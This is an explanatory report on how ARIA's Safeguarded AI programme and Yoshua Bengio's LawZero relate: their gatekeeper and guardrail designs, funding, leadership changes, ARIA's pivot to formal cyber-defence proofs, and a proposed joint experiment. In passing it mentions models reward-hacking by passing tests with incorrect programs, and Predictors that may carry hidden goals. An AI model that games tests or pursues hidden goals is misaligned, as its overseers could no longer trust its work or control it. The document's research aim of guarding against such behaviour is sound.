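A delivery system of this kind would need modelling tools like those ARIA funds and a Predictor like the one LawZero is developing. ARIA made Bengio the scientific director of Safeguarded AI in August 2024, which suggested that one programme might build both, but the two efforts have since diverged. Bengio and Dalrymple co-wrote the framework paper, but there is no mention of a joint system, grant or experiment on ARIA's programme pages or LawZero's home page.

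### Two agendas meet in 2024

Bengio and Dalrymple each started this work before they had a common name for it. In the December talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) asked how to get quantitative safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors. Bengio then published a blog post on a cautious Scientist AI on 26 February 2024. ARIA published Dalrymple's original thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024.

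The May 2024 framework paper brought both agendas under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Bengio and Dalrymple; Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director; Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who leads an ARIA project on certifying AI agents; and Joseph Halpern, who had already co-written the causal definition of harm.

The paper uses Bengio's agenda as one of its main examples but doesn't commit to a particular design, so researchers could co-author it even if they disagreed about how to build the world model or the verifier.

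Bengio and colleagues released their bounds on the probability of harm on 9 August 2024 and placed the work within the new framework. Bengio was the only one of the seven authors who had also co-written the framework paper. An online post introducing the bounds paper contrasts its method with *model-checking*, in which software examines every behaviour that a formal model allows. The post describes the aim as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to "a formal proof of safety".

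Five of the seven also worked on Bengio and colleagues' fuller Scientist AI proposal of February 2025. Its 13 authors list affiliations with Mila (the AI institute Bengio founded in Montreal), the Université de Montréal, McGill, Berkeley and Imperial College London. None lists ARIA, although Bengio had held his post there for six months.

### Bengio's post at ARIA

ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (7 August 2024) attributes the appointment to the similarity between ARIA's and Bengio's agendas. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Bengio wanted efficient ways to give high assurance that an AI system wouldn't take harmful actions.

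Bengio's job was to give scientific and strategic advice to ARIA's team and the researchers it funded, while Dalrymple continued to run the programme. Bengio was to advise on all of it but concentrate on the machine learning and applications strands. These would have had to turn the mathematics into a working gatekeeper and then try it on something like an electricity grid.

The machine-learning strand was also the most likely place for the two agendas to share funding. In the newsletter version of the announcement, ARIA invited people to help establish a nonprofit to lead this research. ARIA planned to award the organisation £18 million and to require strong governance and security. In a first phase, it would pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Dalrymple's plan for a neural network that estimates probabilities by amortised inference belonged to this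 strand, so the winning team might have built something quite close to a Predictor.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with closely related aims, in June 2025, but that doesn't show that it is the organisation ARIA had in mind. LawZero says it grew out of Mila, and neither LawZero's nor ARIA's account of its own history mentions an application from LawZero to ARIA.

It is unclear whether Bengio still holds the ARIA post. The announcement gave no end date. The title slide of his 2 October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), lists his positions at the Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila, but none at ARIA. ARIA's programme page from November 2026 also leaves him out of the team, though this is weak evidence because it leaves out Ammann too. ARIA has cancelled one of the two strands he was to concentrate on and given the other a new purpose, which is a stronger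 reason to doubt that he is still active.

### A seminar on Bayesian oracles

Bengio also presented his work to the wider group of researchers interested in the framework. Lummis (2024), in *GSAI Seminar November 2024*, invited them to his 14 November talk, part of a monthly series on guaranteed-safe AI. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars page for the talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, lists 98 attendees.

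The abstract covers problems that Bengio's papers also discuss, such as the true theory being only a "minority voice" about harm, and loopholes that training could create in a neural network's estimates. Bengio also asked whether an oracle could serve as the intelligence behind an agent, and whether cautious bounds on harm could make up for the agent's imperfections.

The seminar is good evidence that the two groups exchanged ideas, but it didn't involve a shared model or dataset. Bengio appeared there under his Montreal titles, although ARIA had appointed him three months earlier.

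### LawZero becomes a separate organisation

Mila (2025) announced on 28 March that Bengio would step back from its scientific direction and take the title of founder and scientific advisor. The change gave him more time for AI safety research and international work on AI governance. LawZero launched in June.

The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero started with US$30 million. That was about C$41 million at the time, which may be why Be Giant gives $40 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* later reports a total of more than US$35 million. The Gates grant, whose size LawZero didn't disclose, was for new benchmarks and algorithms.

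Other early money came from donors who support work on AI risk, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. LawZero could therefore hire researchers and begin building Scientist AI without an ARIA grant. It could also choose a first product other than the tools ARIA needed.

### ARIA cancels its machine-learning strand

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explains why the programme changed direction. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the abilities the machine-learning strand was supposed to develop would arrive soon anyway.

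When applications for the £18 million were about to close, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive both agreed.

ARIA stopped because it was betting that general-purpose models would soon be able to use its formal tools, not because the gatekeeper idea had failed a test or because it had found a flaw in Bayesian methods. Claude's work on 123 software libraries showed less than a year later that this was a good bet for writing proofs.

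However, a proof checker can't confirm the probabilities in a learned world model. Faster progress in frontier AI could remove the need for a specialised proof writer without giving anyone a reason to trust a model's estimates, which is the problem LawZero works on.

Dalrymple also wanted AI companies to use ARIA's tools in training. In ordinary coding exercises, a model can earn a reward for an incorrect program that passes a few test cases. This is much harder when the model must also prove that the program is correct in every case.

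ARIA next dropped the second round of physical applications but let the existing projects finish. It had planned to show that people could deploy powerful AI more safely through a gatekeeper than through a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said this plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that the assumption had turned out to be false.

### A new director and a narrower first target

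ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026) reports that Dalrymple had handed Safeguarded AI to Ammann after almost three years. He became a technical advisor. ARIA's directors usually serve for three years, with a possible extension of two, so his departure alone isn't a sign of trouble. Ammann had helped run the programme since before its launch and, like Dalrymple, is an author of the framework paper.

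In the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA explains that it no longer expects timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. This shift weakened the link to Bengio's work more than the change of director did, because the two agendas had mainly the gatekeeper in common when ARIA appointed Bengio.

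The two programmes' mathematics is still compatible. The thesis still aims to combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. One of its example specifications is an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is similar to the comparison in LawZero's guardrail. Its reading list includes the 2024 framework paper but nothing on Scientist AI.

On 20 May, ARIA opened a call worth £20 million for AI-assisted formal methods in cyber defence. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software with machine-checked security proofs. An independent "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to attack the results.

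The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. A red team, which can watch the whole process, then has a week to break it. The blue team uses the last week to study the attacks and choose its next target. ARIA wants the attacks to expose gaps in the specifications. For example, a program could protect its stored passwords perfectly but print them in an error report because the specification didn't forbid it.

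ARIA limits the claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a computer. This excludes phishing, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost. The excluded attacks depend heavily on what people do. A Predictor might help to forecast that behaviour, but ARIA's first cybersecurity projects don't try to prove anything about it.

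By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, slightly more than it had announced. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

### LawZero's money and plans in 2026

LawZero kept the idea of a gatekeeper. When it published its mathematical safety case in July 2026, its head of research and development, Iulian Serban, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring and guarding frontier systems. LawZero proposed experiments to test the safety case's assumptions and said it was already researching extensions that would let Scientist AI act as an agent.

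LawZero (2026) then announced on 16 September that the governments of Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, far more than LawZero had raised before. LawZero's home page lists only "up to $300M", but the amount is in Canadian dollars according to the press release. At recent exchange rates, the maximum is more than twice the £59 million behind Safeguarded AI.

Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help LawZero open a Berlin office and set up a partnership for computing power in Canada. The Canadian government had promised its support earlier. According to The Logic's account of that promise, the minister responsible, Evan Solomon, argued that Canada needed its own infrastructure for safety research. The chip maker NVIDIA also supports LawZero.

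The money could pay for experiments that the Scientist AI proposal still lacks, such as training many Predictors from scratch to see how often dangerous ones appear. But a large budget doesn't supply a formal world model or a proven limit on the Predictor's error.

The table compares the programmes at the end of 2026.

| | Safeguarded AI | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £59 million from ARIA | More than US$35 million raised in 2025, and up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |
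| Main product | Open-source tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs | A Predictor that first serves as a guardrail for other AI systems |
| What users have to trust | The model, the specification and a small proof checker | The training, the data, the prior and the software around the Predictor |
| First tests | Software that a red team attacks every eight weeks | Experiments on the assumptions of the safety case |
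| Timetable | The programme ends in late 2027. | LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. |

### What is on record, and what each side needs

The links between the two programmes through papers and people all date from 2024. Bengio and ARIA's leaders wrote the framework paper together. The harm-bound paper uses the framework's terms but came from Bengio's own collaborators. Bengio's post at ARIA is the only formal tie on record between the institutions.

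Evidence of shared funding is harder to find. ARIA's list of 22 theory projects includes teams from Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, but none from LawZero or Mila. The September 2026 version of ARIA's *Funded projects* marks some of these projects as closed, including Kosoy's, while Staton's work on probability continues. LawZero's home page lists its donors and government partners and doesn't mention ARIA. A joint grant or a working system would probably appear on these pages, though private conversations wouldn't.

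ARIA would benefit from a good source of probabilities when it moves beyond software. For example, its tools are meant to represent uncertain demand for a medicine, but someone still has to estimate that demand. ARIA also recognises that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. It wants tools that show people hidden assumptions, and a Predictor could do some of this.

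The thesis also lists the reliability of AI agents as an open question. If LawZero's training method works, it would give ARIA a safer assistant for writing world models.

LawZero needs formal tools just as much, because the software around the Predictor has to apply the guardrail every time. Engineers could use ARIA's tools to prove that no answer leaves the system without passing the guardrail. The proof would hold even if the Predictor's estimates were poor, so LawZero wouldn't have to make them accurate first. ARIA's project on containing AI agents may produce useful methods.

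ARIA's work could also supply training data for the Predictor. A large open library of checked proofs would be well suited to this, since proven statements count as facts in the Predictor's training data. The library would mostly help the Predictor learn mathematics and software, and would help it learn little about epidemics.

A small joint experiment could test the point on which the programmes differ most. ARIA's SAILS team has already modelled pharmaceutical supply chains. Researchers could give a Predictor and an ordinary frontier model the same past records from such supply chains, then ask both for the chances of busy days and late trucks over the following months. If a system gives each of 1,000 independent events a 10% chance, about 100 should happen. If 130 happen, the system is probably underestimating the risk, since chance alone would rarely produce so many.

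The researchers could then put both sets of estimates into the same formal model and compare how often each would have led to approval of a plan that left a hospital short of supplies. If the Predictor did clearly better, that would suggest ARIA had been too quick to rely on frontier models for this part of the job. If the two did equally well, LawZero would have to base its argument on the risk of hidden goals, which an experiment with ordinary deliveries might never reveal.

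There is little time for such an experiment within the current programme, Safeguarded AI, which ends in December 2027. LawZero expects to show its first working products that same year. ARIA has fully funded its tools, but in May 2026 it still had money to allocate for applications, and it is considering another call in 2027.
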